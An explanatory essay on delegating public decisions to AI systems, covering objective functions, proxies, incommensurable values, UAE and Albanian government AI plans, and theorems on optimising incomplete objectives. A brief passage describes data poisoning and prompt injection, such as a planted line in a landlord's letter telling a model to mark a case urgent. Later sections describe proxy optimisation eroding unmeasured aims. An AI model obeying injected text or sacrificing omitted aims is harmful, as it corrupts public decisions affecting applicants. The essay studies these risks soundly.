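# Delegating public decisions to AI systems: unmeasurable objectives and input manipulation

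## What does it mean to delegate a public decision to an AI system?

*Delegation* means letting a system's output settle a public decision, either formally or because officials almost always follow it. Governments have long used formulas and software to help make public decisions. Levy, Chasalow and Riley (2021), in *Algorithms and Decision-Making in the Public Sector*, name the RAND Corporation, a think tank, as an early promoter of the practice in American cities. Such tools now influence decisions ranging from how to collect waste to whether to jail a defendant before trial.

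Delegation is contentious for two reasons. Public decisions usually serve several aims, some of which are hard to measure, and people with a stake in the result have a reason to tamper with the material the system learns from or reads. Human officials face the same difficulties, since they weigh vague aims and hear from lobbyists, so it is more useful to compare an AI system with them than with an ideal judge.

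### From an aim to a ranked list

Suppose a city has 100 vacant flats and 1,000 families on its waiting list. The council wants the flats to go to the families who need them most. It also wants to give weight to how long families have waited, and it would like them to stay near the relatives who look after their children.

Software can pursue these aims only through something it can compute. The city therefore writes an *objective function*, the formula that scores outcomes and that the system tries to make as large as possible:

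total = sum, over the families who get a flat, of (a × r + b × t)

Here r is the estimated chance, in per cent, that a family will enter a homeless shelter within a year if it gets no flat, and t is the number of years it has waited. The multipliers a and b are *weights*, which determine how much each aim counts relative to the other. If any flat suits any family, the system maximizes the total by calculating each family's points and giving flats to the families with the most points first.

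Small changes in the weights can reverse the order. Suppose family A has a 30 per cent risk and has waited two years, while family B has a 20 per cent risk and has waited six. With one point for each percentage point of risk and two for each year, A gets 34 points and B gets 32. If each year is worth three points instead, B leads by 38 to 36.

Shelter entry is a *proxy*, a measurable quantity used in place of the actual aim, which here is need. It misses a family that sleeps on a cousin's floor and never appears in a shelter's register. The formula also has no term for keeping families near their relatives, which has the same effect as giving that aim a weight of zero. That aim may be an *unmeasurable objective*, a public aim that no number can fully express, for lack of data, agreement or a common scale. Two values that cannot be placed on a common scale are *incommensurable*.

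Nobody knows r in advance, so the city has to estimate it from *training data*, the examples, texts and human ratings from which a system learns. The city has old files on applicants who got no flat, and shelter registers that show what became of them. Levy and colleagues point out that such a system uses two algorithms. A training algorithm looks for a pattern in the old files and produces the second algorithm, a learned model, which takes in a new family's details and returns a prediction. The model and the weights together form the city's *decision rule*, the mapping from the facts of a case to a decision, which officials could also have written by hand. When the system runs, it reads *live input*, which here means each family's application form, landlord's letter and tax record. The output is a list from 1 to 1,000.

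Anyone who wants a different list can try to change the objective, the training data or the live input. Changing the objective looks like ordinary politics, as when an association of long-waiting tenants persuades the council to raise the points for each year of waiting from two to three, which moves family B above family A. Changing the training data is less noticeable. If one shelter logs everyone who comes in for a meal as an overnight guest, the model will overrate the risk in that shelter's district. A family or its paid adviser can change the live input by submitting a forged eviction notice.

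*Input manipulation* means changing training data or live inputs to change a system's decisions. One form is *data poisoning*, in which someone plants material in the training data so that the trained system behaves as they want. Another is *prompt injection*, which becomes possible when a language model (software that learns from large bodies of text to interpret and produce text) reads the documents. The attacker adds text to a document, such as a line in a landlord's letter telling the model to mark the case urgent, and the model treats that text as an instruction instead of as content.

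*Gaming* means changing real behaviour, rather than falsifying information, to score better under a decision rule. A family is gaming if it spends a week in a shelter purely to move up the list. The city could switch to a lottery with one ticket for every applicant. This would be *strategyproof*, meaning that nobody could gain by misreporting their information or preferences, but it would also ignore need. *Goodhart's law*, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that a statistical regularity tends to break down once someone uses it for control. For example, exam results are a fair guide to what pupils have learned until a school ties teachers' pay to them and lessons turn into practice for the exam.

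### Advice, defaults and decisions without review

The city can give the system's ranked list more or less authority. If the list is advisory, a caseworker sees a score with each file but draws up her own list. If it is the default, it takes effect unless a caseworker changes it. If there is no review, the system sends out the offers itself, and a person looks at a case only after a family appeals, and perhaps not even then.

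Only the last arrangement formally takes the decision away from officials, but advice can do the same in practice. A caseworker with sixty files a day has about eight minutes for each. If she departs from the score, she may have to write a justification and take the blame if the family she moved down becomes homeless, and she can avoid both by following it. She may also have no independent information, because her screen shows the same records that went into the score. If she changes two places in every hundred, the other 98 stay as the system set them, and the city has delegated the decision without voting to do so.

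Santoro (2026), in *Where is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI?*, argues that the timing of review matters as much as its thoroughness. The reviewer comes in after others have chosen the objectives, the weights and the measures of performance. She can catch a wrong address, but she cannot see that a year of waiting counts for two points instead of three, and a list that follows correctly from a bad weight contains no error for her to find. Santoro calls the faith in such review the "oversight fallacy". He does not count how often officials overrule recommendations, so his argument explains how advice can become a decision but not how often it does.

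To write a formula, the city has to specify how much need counts against waiting time, whereas an official who weighs the two in her head leaves no record of the weights she used. Levy and colleagues note that this step can turn vague policy judgements into concrete ones, which gives critics and courts something definite to contest. The benefit depends on the city publishing the weights and letting people argue about them before the system runs.

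### Rules, predictions and choices between aims

How much of a decision a city delegates also depends on what the system is working out. Some systems apply a settled rule, such as paying a pension to everyone above a certain age with enough years of contributions. People have already chosen between aims, and the software carries out their choice. Officials may still blame the software. Levy and colleagues recount how staff at Stanford's medical centre faulted a "very complex algorithm" when the centre's plan for Covid-19 vaccines put senior administrators ahead of frontline workers, although the algorithm had followed the rules that decision-makers gave it.

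Other systems predict an outcome. Santoro gives the example of Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which uses a machine-learning system to combine administrative records into risk scores for child welfare screening. Someone can later check a prediction, at least in part, by seeing whether the event happened.

A system that chooses between competing aims has no such test, because no later event will show whether a year of waiting was worth three percentage points of risk. Santoro imagines a city platform that coordinates traffic, energy, policing and budgets, and sets its own intermediate goals as it balances cost against environmental targets. Each step follows from the objectives, yet after a while no single official can explain how the system resolved the trade-offs. Santoro says that public administration has not yet fully adopted integrated systems of this kind, but these are the systems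 that fully raise the question of unmeasurable objectives, and they are the subject here.

A prediction can also involve an unstated choice between aims. Levy and colleagues describe a tool built by Santa Clara County, California, that uses data from seven county agencies to predict which homeless people will become costly users of public services in the next year. The county wanted to give those people priority for permanent housing. The tool answers a factual question about who will be costly, but whether cost should decide who gets a home is a policy question. If nobody has settled that question beforehand, the tool's builders settle it when they choose what to predict.

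### How far delegation had gone by late 2026

Two governments have announced delegation on a scale that would reach such choices. Both have since described something more modest.

In April 2026 the United Arab Emirates set out a plan to move half of its government sectors, services and operations to "agentic AI" within two years. An AI agent is a program that takes a series of steps towards a goal with little supervision. The official announcement, Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI*, describes "autonomous execution and decision-making" and actions "without human intervention". It also says the government will assess ministers and directors general on how well and how fast they adopt the change.

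In May the cabinet approved a list of services for the first phase and a programme to train 80,000 federal employees, according to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet meeting*. The government also launched its first agents that month, for tax auditing, procurement, customer service and technical support. According to The National's *UAE launches first batch of AI agents to aid tax audits* (2026), the procurement agent supports purchasing teams, and the customer service agent finds information for human staff. Going by these descriptions, the agents help staff by giving advice or doing clerical work.

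Officials' language changed in the same way. Zawya's *UAE's new government work model to deploy Agentic AI in public services* quotes Mohammad Al Gergawi, the minister who chairs the project's committee, as saying that agentic AI "does not replace people". The slogan at an August workshop for more than 100 federal officials was "Human leads, AI enables", according to ANI's *UAE Launches Agentic AI Drive to Transform 50% of Government Operations* (2026). But the workshop launched a part of the project that covers strategy and policy. Al Gergawi's ministry wants to convert 75 per cent of its operations to agentic AI, and its targets include faster drafting of policies and legislation. That work involves competing aims far more than technical support does.

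By late November the cabinet had approved a strategy and a shared platform, FedAI, on which federal bodies can build and run agents. The National's *Sheikh Hamdan oversees expansion of government AI ecosystem as 17 partners join* (2026) reports the first group of partners. *UAE Enlists 17 AI Partners to Run Half Its Government* (Faisal, 2026) lists Microsoft, IBM, Oracle and Google Cloud among them, and still describes the 50 per cent as a goal.

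Whether the government reaches that goal will depend on what it counts. Mohamed Roushdy, a finance-company executive quoted in Computer Weekly's *UAE targets agentic AI to power half of government operations*, thinks 50 per cent is achievable if AI-assisted services count, but sees fully autonomous decisions in complex areas as much harder. Levy and colleagues describe a similar problem of definition in New York City, where a task force on automated decisions spent months unable to agree on what its subject covered and debated whether to include a spreadsheet. In the UAE, the people whose performance depends on adoption have an interest in a broad definition.

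Ramos, a former UNESCO official, and Stojmenova Duh, a former Slovenian minister for digital transformation, called the plan "reckless" and objected to judging ministries by their speed of adoption. They cite the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, Australia's Robodebt scheme for recovering welfare payments, and algorithms that cut home care in Arkansas and Idaho. These cases are serious warnings about systems that people could not effectively challenge, but each involved a fairly narrow task, such as flagging fraud or calculating a debt. They are weaker evidence about systems that would have to weigh one public aim against another.

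In September 2025 Albanian Prime Minister Edi Rama presented Diella, an AI system with a female avatar, as the minister for public procurement. He said it would manage and award all public tenders, according to Reporter.gr's *Ράμα*. The article added that the government had given no details of human oversight or the risk of manipulation. Rama has also said that the government was not delegating final decisions to Diella, according to El País' *Albania, el laboratorio de Europa en el que la IA combate* (2026). An essay from TRT World classed Diella as a "supervised workflow tool".

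Diella's known work has been outside procurement. It began in 2025 as a virtual assistant on e-Albania, the state's online portal, where it helps people and businesses obtain official documents. The government's statements about procurement in November 2026 mostly describe plans. That month, Rama presented a centralised purchasing model in which AI will analyse risk, prepare paperwork and keep a virtual file on each business, and he said that work on the new system was beginning, as Albeu's *Rama on the new procurement model* reported. A second system, Gjoni, is to join Diella for some procurement processes. Rama promised that anyone with concerns would be able to check the process by hand, according to Albeu's *After “Diella,” “Gjoni” is created*. The government's summary, the Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar, më shumë transparencë*, states that humans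 will continue to make the decisions.

Even the starting date is unclear. In an undated government notice, the Media and Information Agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike*, the economy minister's target for bringing AI into procurement is the autumn of the following year. In the headline of Abc News' *Fondet do gjurmohen nga tenderi te fiskalizimi*, from October 2026, she says its use will start within the autumn.

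The people who build and run Diella may have friends and fear reprisals, even if technology does not, as Rama argued in making the case for it. El País reported in February 2026 that prosecutors had put the director of the state agency behind Diella and her deputy under house arrest in a corruption investigation that includes allegations of rigged public tenders.

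## Why can some public objectives not be measured?

The housing formula had no term for keeping families near their relatives. The city could probably add one by asking applicants for their relatives' addresses, but other aims would remain unmeasurable however much data it collected. An aim can be unmeasurable because no data on it exist, because people disagree about what it means, because it has no common scale with the other values at stake, or because nobody can say what the aim is until the event happens. Better records help only with missing data, so a government that wants to delegate a decision needs to know which problem it has.

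### Missing records and disputed meanings

The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen once asked machine-learning researchers how they had defined "good art" for a system they were building to make it. They had used Netflix data on hours of engagement, and when he objected, they offered to use any large dataset that captured good art better. In *The Limits of Data* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2024), Nguyen argues that nobody is likely to produce one, because institutions need information that many people can record in the same way and that strangers can add up. A teacher's written comments can take account of what a particular student was trying to do, but a university cannot average comments, so it averages letter grades.

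Public bodies face the same constraint. A city planning an overpass can easily get figures on traffic and journey times, but it is harder to measure how much uglier the city would become or how a wall between two neighbourhoods would affect community life. In other cases the activity itself is hard to observe. Nguyen takes an example from the anthropologist Sally Engle Merry, who studied the US State Department's reports on sex trafficking. Trafficking is extremely hard to count, so the reports relied on conviction rates. A country that reduced trafficking by reducing poverty would have fewer traffickers to convict, so its record would look worse.

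Governments can fill some gaps in their data. A city can pay for noise meters and surveys, and it can use language models to read thousands of written comments, but none of these methods can recover what nobody observed.

People may also disagree about what an objective means, and even perfect records would not settle that. Nguyen describes a case from the ethicists Sina Fazelpour and David Danks in which developers trained algorithms to predict "student success". Administrators set the target and typically defined success as graduating and not dropping out. Students might have preferred a definition that included mental health or a rich social life. A university could measure all of these every term and still not know how much each should count toward success. It could hold a vote to decide, but the vote would choose a definition rather than measure success.

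### Values with no common scale

Suppose a council agrees on what it values and has excellent data. It owns an old burial ground, and it can either preserve the site or build a clinic there that would provide 20,000 appointments a year. After long discussion the councillors conclude that neither option is better than the other. It might seem to follow that the two are equally good. Philosophers test that inference with the *small-improvement argument*, which Henrik Andersson and Nien-hê Hsieh set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*. Applied to the council, it runs as follows:

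1. The clinic is neither better nor worse than the burial ground.
2. A clinic with 20,100 appointments is better than a clinic with 20,000.
3. The clinic with 20,100 appointments is still not better than the burial ground.
4. Therefore the original clinic and the burial ground are not equally good either.

If two options are equally good, anything better than one must also be better than the other. If two envelopes each held £50, adding a penny to one would settle the choice between them. An extra 100 appointments at the clinic does not settle the choice between the clinic and the burial ground, so the two were not equally good.

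An objective function u gives every option a number, and of any two numbers either one is larger or they are equal. Premise 1 rules out a larger number for either option, so u(clinic) = u(burial ground). Premise 2 requires u(bigger clinic) > u(clinic), so u(bigger clinic) > u(burial ground), which contradicts premise 3. If the councillors' judgements are right, no set of weights can reproduce them, because a single formula will always produce either a ranking or a tie that one more appointment would break.

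Philosophers disagree about what the argument shows. Joseph Raz, a legal philosopher, illustrated it in 1986 with a choice between a successful career as a lawyer and one as a clarinettist. *Value Incomparability and Indeterminacy* (Constantinescu, 2011) states his position precisely. It is false that either career is better than the other, and also false that they are equal. Raz holds that a person can still justifiably choose either career, because there are good reasons for each.

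In *The possibility of parity*, Ruth Chang (2002) argued for a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal, which she called being "on a par". She compares Mozart with Michelangelo for creativity. Neither seems more creative, and their fields differ so much that it would be odd to call them exactly equal. To show that they are still comparable, she imagines a line of sculptors, each slightly less creative than the last, running from Michelangelo down to someone who is clearly worse than Mozart and therefore comparable with him. Chang holds that one small difference in a single respect cannot turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one, so Michelangelo must be comparable with Mozart too.

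In Chang's view, a choice is rational only if some positive relation holds between the options. A council that has to defend its choice could therefore justify picking either of two options that are on a par, but not choosing between options that are truly incomparable.

John Broome thinks that both accounts mistake vagueness for something more unusual. His paper *Incommensurateness Is Vagueness* starts with colours. Some shades are definitely redder than a given reddish orange, others definitely are not, and the shades in between are borderline. He treats "better" the same way. A vague claim is definitely true only if it is true on every acceptable way of making its terms precise.

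The housing formula shows how vagueness could produce the pattern in the small-improvement argument. Suppose any weight between two and three points for a year of waiting is acceptable. As before, family A beats family B at the lower weight and loses at the higher one. If A's risk rises from 30 to 31 per cent, A gets 35 points to B's 32 at the lower weight, but 37 to B's 38 at the higher. A's claim is stronger than before at every acceptable weight, but it is still not definitely stronger than B's.

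Broome used to rest much of his case on the collapsing principle, which holds that if X is definitely not better than Y, while Y is not definitely not better than X, then Y is definitely better. He now accepts that Luke Elson and others have found counterexamples, though he thinks the principle may hold in common cases. He relies more on how comparisons change by degrees. In his example, a student of Jean-Paul Sartre's in wartime France had to choose between staying with his mother and leaving to join the Free French Forces. As the student's chances of reaching Britain improve, the case for leaving grows gradually stronger, even while neither choice is definitely better. Vagueness explains this easily, because leaving is better on more and more of the acceptable precise meanings of "better". Elson defends the same view in *Incommensurability as Vagueness* without using the collapsing principle.

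If it is vague whether a man is bald, people can stipulate that he is, and no question remains. Chang objects in *Are Hard Cases Vague Cases?* that if people stipulate that investment banking is a better career than interior design, the original question remains as open as before.

This dispute affects how a city should regard its weights. If Broome is right, setting a year of waiting at 2.5 points is like setting the voting age at 18, because the law needs a line somewhere and any line within the borderline region will do. If Chang is right, whether a year of waiting is worth that much remains a substantive question even after the council has voted. Some philosophers hold instead that an exact ranking exists and people don't know it, but the city would have no way to look it up. On all these views, the council has to choose the weight because no dataset contains it.

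### How cost-benefit analysis copes

Governments faced such comparisons long before AI. Cost-benefit analysis adds up a policy's expected costs and benefits in money, which puts as much as possible on one scale. Where a policy affects the risk of death, analysts use the *value of a statistical life*, the total that a group of people would pay for small reductions in risk that together prevent one expected death.

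The US Department of Transportation values preventing one expected death at $14.2 million in analyses with a base year of 2025. This equals 100,000 people each paying $142 to lower their own risk of death by one in 100,000. Economists infer such amounts from ordinary behaviour. *Revised Departmental Guidance 2016* (2016) notes that people already consider safety when they choose jobs and buy products.

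The number is less exact than it looks. The department still uses the method in its *Revised Departmental Guidance 2013* (2013), which put the value at $9.1 million and required analysts to test $5.2 million and $12.9 million as well. A crash barrier that cost $8 million per life saved would have passed at the central value and failed at the low one. The method also depends on private choices that reveal what people would pay. People make such choices about their own safety, but not about fairness between neighbourhoods.

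When analysts cannot price an effect, they can use *break-even analysis* to work out how large it would have to be to change the decision. Suppose the overpass would bring measurable net benefits of $5 million a year but cut off a neighbourhood of 20,000 people. The city should build it unless keeping the neighbourhood connected is worth more than $250 a year to each resident. Most councillors would find the decision easy if the threshold were $2 or $20,000. At $250, they still have to make the hard judgement of whether the connection is worth that much.

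Analysts can also leave an effect out of the total and describe it in words. An official who reads the description can decide how much the effect should matter, but a system that maximises the total gives it no weight.

A dispute in the United States shows how much can depend on where an effect appears in an analysis. On 12 January 2026 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) published its analysis of a rule on stationary combustion turbines. The analysis no longer put a dollar value on the health benefits of reducing fine particles and ozone, according to Harvard's Environmental and Energy Law Program's *EPA Ceased Monetization of Public Health Benefits in Air Regulations* (2026). The rule weakened pollution limits on power plant turbines that burn fossil fuels, as GBH's *The EPA is changing how it considers the costs and benefits* (2026) reported.

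According to Newsday, the EPA under President Biden expected its proposed rule on fine particles to prevent up to 4,500 premature deaths by 2032 and to yield as much as $77 in health benefits for every dollar spent.

The EPA now argues that its earlier practice gave the public "a false sense of precision". Axios' *The fallout from EPA's pollution shift* (2026) quotes a spokesperson as saying that declining to monetise an effect does not mean ignoring it, and reports that the agency will resume monetising once updated models meet "rigorous" standards. In *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits*, the research institute Resources for the Future counters that uncertainty has always been part of regulatory analysis, and that the agency has abandoned its own guidelines.

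The EPA's complaint about precision is a good reason to publish a range, as the Department of Transportation does, but a much weaker reason to publish no number. The agency had a method and decades of practice, so the benefits were not unmeasurable in the way that beauty is. Officials can also leave an aim out of the calculation by declaring that they do not trust the measurement.

### Does every decision imply a price anyway?

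Defenders of pricing reply to all these difficulties that a council cannot avoid putting an implicit price on life. If it spends $5 million on a junction expected to save one life, but refuses to spend $20 million on another with the same expected benefit, it has acted as if a life were worth between $5 million and $20 million. They argue that the council may as well state a price and let people criticise it.

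The reply is persuasive where officials make similar decisions repeatedly. If a council spends $20 million per life saved on one road but refuses to spend $5 million per life on another, it could save more lives with the same budget, and nobody will notice until someone works out the prices. A stated price also guards against a problem that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes for incommensurable options. Someone who chooses music over law might later switch to a slightly worse legal career, and then to a musical career slightly worse than her first. Each switch looks permissible, but together they leave her worse off. A public body whose members and moods change could make a similar series of switches.

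But a decision shows less about prices than the reply assumes. Refusing to spend $20 million shows only that the implied price was below that amount. If nine councillors split five to four, they may have had nine different prices in mind, and the council as a whole may have had none. And if it was reasonable to choose either the clinic or the burial ground, the vote for the clinic doesn't show that the clinic was worth more.

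Raz raises a deeper difficulty with the case of someone who is offered a large sum to leave their spouse for a month. Most people would be indignant. Raz thinks that refusing to treat companionship as exchangeable for money is part of what it takes to have such a relationship, so their indignation need not mean that they would accept a larger sum. He also doesn't think companionship is worth more than money, because then anyone who took the money would be acting against reason.

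Chang objects that this makes incommensurability depend on which social conventions a person has joined. The objection is weaker for public institutions, because many of them consist of conventions. For example, a court that named a price for a verdict, however high, would no longer function as a court.

The reply is therefore partly right about delegation. A system that maximises a total will apply some rate of exchange between aims, even if the rate is zero, so the people who delegate should choose and publish that rate. But the published rate is only a record of their choice, and the system will also apply it to cases they never considered.

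### Aims that politicians leave vague on purpose

Stating the rate also creates political problems. Diane Coyle, an economist at Cambridge, argues in Brookings' *The tensions between explainable AI and good public policy* that many policies have no explicit aim because they began as compromises between people with different goals. In her example of emergency loans to businesses during the pandemic, some supporters might want to help the firms with the most employees, and others the firms most likely to repay. They can agree on who qualifies without settling which aim comes first. Similarly, people who disagree about whether justice is for retribution or rehabilitation can agree on sentencing guidelines.

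Before an algorithm can choose recipients, someone has to tell it whether to save jobs, maximise repayments or give each a weight. This reopens the disagreement that the compromise had put aside, and one side may find that it has lost.

Some decisions can still be automated when their objective is vague. Suppose the parties agree to lend to any firm with fewer than 250 employees and two years of accounts. Software can check both conditions, whatever the parties' reasons for choosing them. But finding the best recipients is a problem for an automated system, because "best" depends on the aim that nobody stated.

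Coyle's main example is the algorithm that replaced school examinations in the United Kingdom during the pandemic. Teachers had submitted expected grades and ranked their pupils. The algorithm gave most weight to matching each school's past distribution of grades, which lowered the grades of strong pupils at schools that had usually done poorly. It left out small classes because they had too few observations, so affluent private schools with small classes escaped the downgrading. After a few days of uproar, the government dropped the results and used the teachers' grades.

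According to Coyle, the government had wanted to prevent grade inflation but had not said so publicly beforehand. No algorithm could have both held each school to its past results and treated each pupil fairly. Coyle also thinks statisticians might have warned of the consequences if they had known the aim. The case is therefore weak support for leaving objectives vague, because the government had in effect chosen between the two aims, and its silence mainly prevented criticism that could have helped.

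Some scholars therefore welcome the pressure to be explicit, and point out that developers can give an algorithm a narrower goal with a fairness rule attached. Coyle accepts that openness about aims might be healthy in the long run, but doubts it would help where people already distrust the police, the courts or the welfare office. Publishing a formula there would make the conflict easier to see without making anyone more willing to accept the result.

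### Aims that people settle during a crisis

Sometimes nobody can state the aim in advance. Jon Danielsson of the London School of Economics and Andreas Uthemann of the Bank of Canada give an example from financial supervision. Their 2023 paper, *On the use of artificial intelligence in financial regulations*, contrasts the routine oversight of banks with the prevention and handling of crises that threaten the whole financial system.

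AI is well suited to routine supervision, which covers matters such as fraud, consumer protection and risk management. Similar events happen often enough to supply plenty of data, the rules usually stay the same while a decision is being made, and mistakes do little harm. When the rules do change, an AI system can learn them from the new text or from what human supervisors do.

Systemic crises provide little data to learn from. According to the database that Danielsson and Uthemann use, a typical member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, has a systemic crisis in about one year out of 43. Banks and public authorities also keep much of their data separate. In 2008, nobody had an overview of the market for structured credit, the products into which banks had packaged risky mortgages.

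Even with complete records, a supervisor would not know where to look for the next crisis. Crises share broad causes, such as heavy borrowing, but each is unique in its details, and regulators usually learn afterwards which data mattered. If they monitored every possible weakness, they would get too many false alarms. Goodhart's law makes the task harder, because banks adjust to new rules and expected rescues. Price records from ordinary times reveal little about what happens when every bank tries to sell at once.

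Even a system that overcame all of this and forecast the crisis correctly would lack a goal precise enough to act on. Authorities can agree in advance to prevent the failure of major banks, but they cannot settle in advance whom to rescue, on what terms or at whose expense, because the answers depend on facts and interests that become clear only during the crisis.

Political leaders usually take charge at that point, since only they have the legitimacy to redistribute large sums or set a law aside. Danielsson and Uthemann cite Switzerland's handling of Credit Suisse as a case where existing law was an obstacle. Ministers, regulators, judges and bankers bring confidential information and different objectives, and they may drop some of their earlier goals. Some solutions are new, such as the Swedish central bank's division of failing banks into a good bank and a bad bank in 1992. The objective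 emerges from these negotiations, so nobody could have written it into a system beforehand.

Danielsson and Uthemann turn the argument into six criteria for judging whether AI suits a task. Their ratings for an easy task and a hard one are far apart:

| Criterion | Question | Fraud, compliance and consumer protection | Global systemic crisis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Is there enough to learn from? | Ample | Very rare or not available |
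| Mutability | Do the rules change in response to events? | Very low | Full |
| Objectives | Can people state clear goals and check actions against them? | Clear | Complex and conflicting |
| Authority | Who would have the power to decide? | A single body | Several bodies, across countries |
| Responsibility | Can people assign blame for damage? | Mostly clear | Unclear even afterwards |
| Consequences | How bad are mistakes? | Small | Very severe |

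The two economists based these ratings on their own judgement, not on a test. They concede that human regulators struggle with crises for many of the same reasons. Some of their doubts about AI concern systems of 2023 and 2024, which they described as matching patterns without understanding them. A more capable system might cope better with an unfamiliar crisis, but greater capability would not solve the problem of defining the goal. Ministers can decide during the crisis who should bear the losses, and they can answer to voters for it. A system can only predict their decision or substitute its own.

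In later work, Danielsson and Uthemann worry that authorities will hand over the hard task anyway. In *How central banks can meet the financial stability challenges* (2025), they expect success on simple jobs to build trust until AI takes on the decisions for which it is least reliable. They also think that private firms' AI systems could compress a crisis from days or weeks into minutes or hours, leaving ministers no time to meet. They therefore suggest that central banks consider lending automatically once market indicators cross preset thresholds, with collateral rules to limit abuse. This would speed up the response but sacrifice some of the deliberation they had earlier described as vital, because officials would have to fix part of the goal before they knew what kind of crisis they were in.

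## What happens when a system optimises only what can be measured?

A government that cannot measure one of its aims can still delegate the decision by leaving that aim out of the objective function. The system will then undermine that aim, because it can take resources away from it without lowering its score.

Suppose a city has ten units of transport money to split between shorter journeys, which it can measure, and keeping neighbourhoods connected, which it cannot. It spends m units on journeys and u units on connection, and the true value of the split is

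value = √m + √u

The square roots mean that each extra unit spent on an aim adds less than the one before. Nobody at city hall knows this formula, but it makes it possible to work out what different splits would really be worth:

| Journeys (m) | Connection (u) | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 4.00 |
| 3 | 7 | 4.38 |
| 5 | 5 | 4.47 |
| 7 | 3 | 4.38 |
| 9 | 1 | 4.00 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.16 |

An even split between journeys and connection is best. A system that maximises m alone spends all ten units on journeys and loses 29 per cent of the achievable value. Much of that loss comes from moving the last unit from connection to journeys, which adds only 0.16 through shorter journeys and removes 1.00 from connection.

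A floor therefore helps a great deal. If the council reserves three units for connection, the system spends the other seven on journeys and the value is 4.38, which is 98 per cent of the best possible. The council doesn't need a precise floor, because any floor between one and nine units gives at least 4.00. It only has to check how much money goes to connection, which is much easier than measuring how much good the money does. But a department could meet the floor by building a footbridge that nobody uses.

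Councillors can also agree on a floor while disagreeing about weights. If connection counts w times as much as journeys, the value is √m + w√u, and the even split beats spending everything on journeys if w is above 0.41. A councillor who thinks connection matters only half as much as journeys should therefore still reject the system's plan.

### Why weak rewards can work better than strong ones

Economists studied this problem in employees long before anyone studied it in software. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, begin with a dispute over paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. A teacher divides her effort between basic skills, which the tests measure, and curiosity and creative thinking, which they don't. The school pays her

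wage = αx + β

where x is the test result, α is the reward for each point and β is fixed pay. In the older theory, which considered one task at a time, a higher α simply produced more work. The main reason to keep it low was that test results depend partly on luck, and employees dislike risky pay. With two tasks, α also affects how the teacher divides her attention. In the formula for the best α, the numerator is

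B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂ / C₂₂)

B₁ is the value to the school of a little more effort on basic skills, and B₂ is the value of a little more effort on creative thinking. C₁₂ measures how much harder the teacher finds further effort on one task when she puts more into the other. C₂₂ measures how quickly teaching creative thinking gets harder as she does more of it. When the tasks compete for her energy, C₁₂ is positive and the best reward for test results falls, because the school cannot pay for creative thinking directly and can encourage it only by paying less for test results. If the tasks support each other, C₁₂ is negative and a larger reward makes sense.

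Sometimes it is best not to reward measured performance at all. Holmstrom and Milgrom consider a builder renovating a house, where the owner can measure his punctuality but not his care. They assume that a job done without any care is worthless. If the owner pays a bonus for punctuality, the builder puts all his effort into finishing on time. If she pays a fixed wage, he has no reason to favour either task and will divide his time as she asks. The fixed wage is better even if the builder doesn't mind risk.

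This result depends on the builder doing some work without a bonus. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people enjoy working up to a point and need incentives only to go beyond it. Software that maximises a formula has no such motive. If the city cuts the weight on journeys to a hundredth, the system will still spend all ten units on them, because the split that maximises m also maximises m/100. The system therefore needs an explicit limit, such as a floor or a penalty for departing from current practice, because a smaller reward doesn't restrain it as it would a person who cares about other things.

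Two other ideas from the model apply more easily to AI systems. Employers can restrict what workers do instead of paying them to do something else, which helps explain why bureaucracies have so many rules. They can also put the easily measured tasks in one job with strong rewards and the rest in another. A city could give a system a fixed share of the budget for planning journeys and leave connection to officials. People would still have to decide how to split the budget first, a choice the system could not make well.

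### The incomplete-objective theorem

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) applied this economic tradition to AI. Contracts are routinely incomplete because nobody can foresee and write down every contingency. Economists therefore study how to design good incomplete contracts. The paper argued that AI researchers should likewise assume that a system's objective will always differ from what people want.

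Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, worked out how costly the difference can be. Their theorem rests on these assumptions:

- A person cares about L attributes of the world, and more of each is better.
- The system's objective includes only some of them, and it increases with each one it includes.
- Resources are limited, so beyond some point more of one attribute means less of another.
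- Changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or very bad.
- At least one omitted attribute can fall very low.

A system that optimises only what can be measured keeps improving its proxy until it can improve it no further. This eventually pushes the person's true utility below any given level, provided that the attribute omitted from the proxy can fall far enough. It happens whichever attributes the designer includes and whatever algorithm the system uses.

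The process can start well, because while some resources are idle, the system can raise the proxy without harming anything else. Once they run out, it can raise the proxy further only by taking resources from some attribute, and taking them from an omitted one doesn't lower the proxy. Each further gain in the included attributes is worth less to the person, while the losses elsewhere grow more serious. True utility therefore falls while the proxy continues to rise. In the transport budget, true utility stops falling at 3.16 because spending on connection cannot go below zero. The theorem also covers worse cases, in which neglect can keep causing harm.

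Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a model of a website that recommends content. Its designers care equally about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, but reward the system only for the first two. Total utility rises, levels off and then falls. The same eventually happens with every other pair of attributes the designers could have rewarded.

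Their first remedy is to limit the system's impact by making it keep every omitted attribute at its present level. Any gain in the proxy is then a real gain. If the city spends three units on each aim and leaves four idle, a system that cannot change spending on connection will spend the idle four on journeys. The value rises from 3.46 to 4.38, the same result as with a floor of three. But designers would have to protect many attributes, including some they have not thought of.

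The second remedy is for a person to check the state of the world at regular intervals and either give the system a new objective or switch it off. This guarantees nothing on its own, because before the first check the system might sacrifice a huge amount of an omitted attribute for a tiny gain in the proxy. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore also require that the system not waste what it takes from omitted attributes, and that it change the world slowly compared with the time between checks. The person can then tell it to improve whichever attributes matter most at the moment, and change the list when others become more pressing. A council that started with one unit on journeys and nine on connection would tell the system to raise spending on journeys, then stop it when that spending reached five units.

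Updating is promising for unmeasurable objectives because the council only has to notice when connection has become the more urgent of the two, without putting a number on it. Combining the remedies works even better. If the person includes only the most and least pressing attributes in each round, and the system holds the rest constant, the process ends at the best achievable state.

### Where the assumptions fail in public policy

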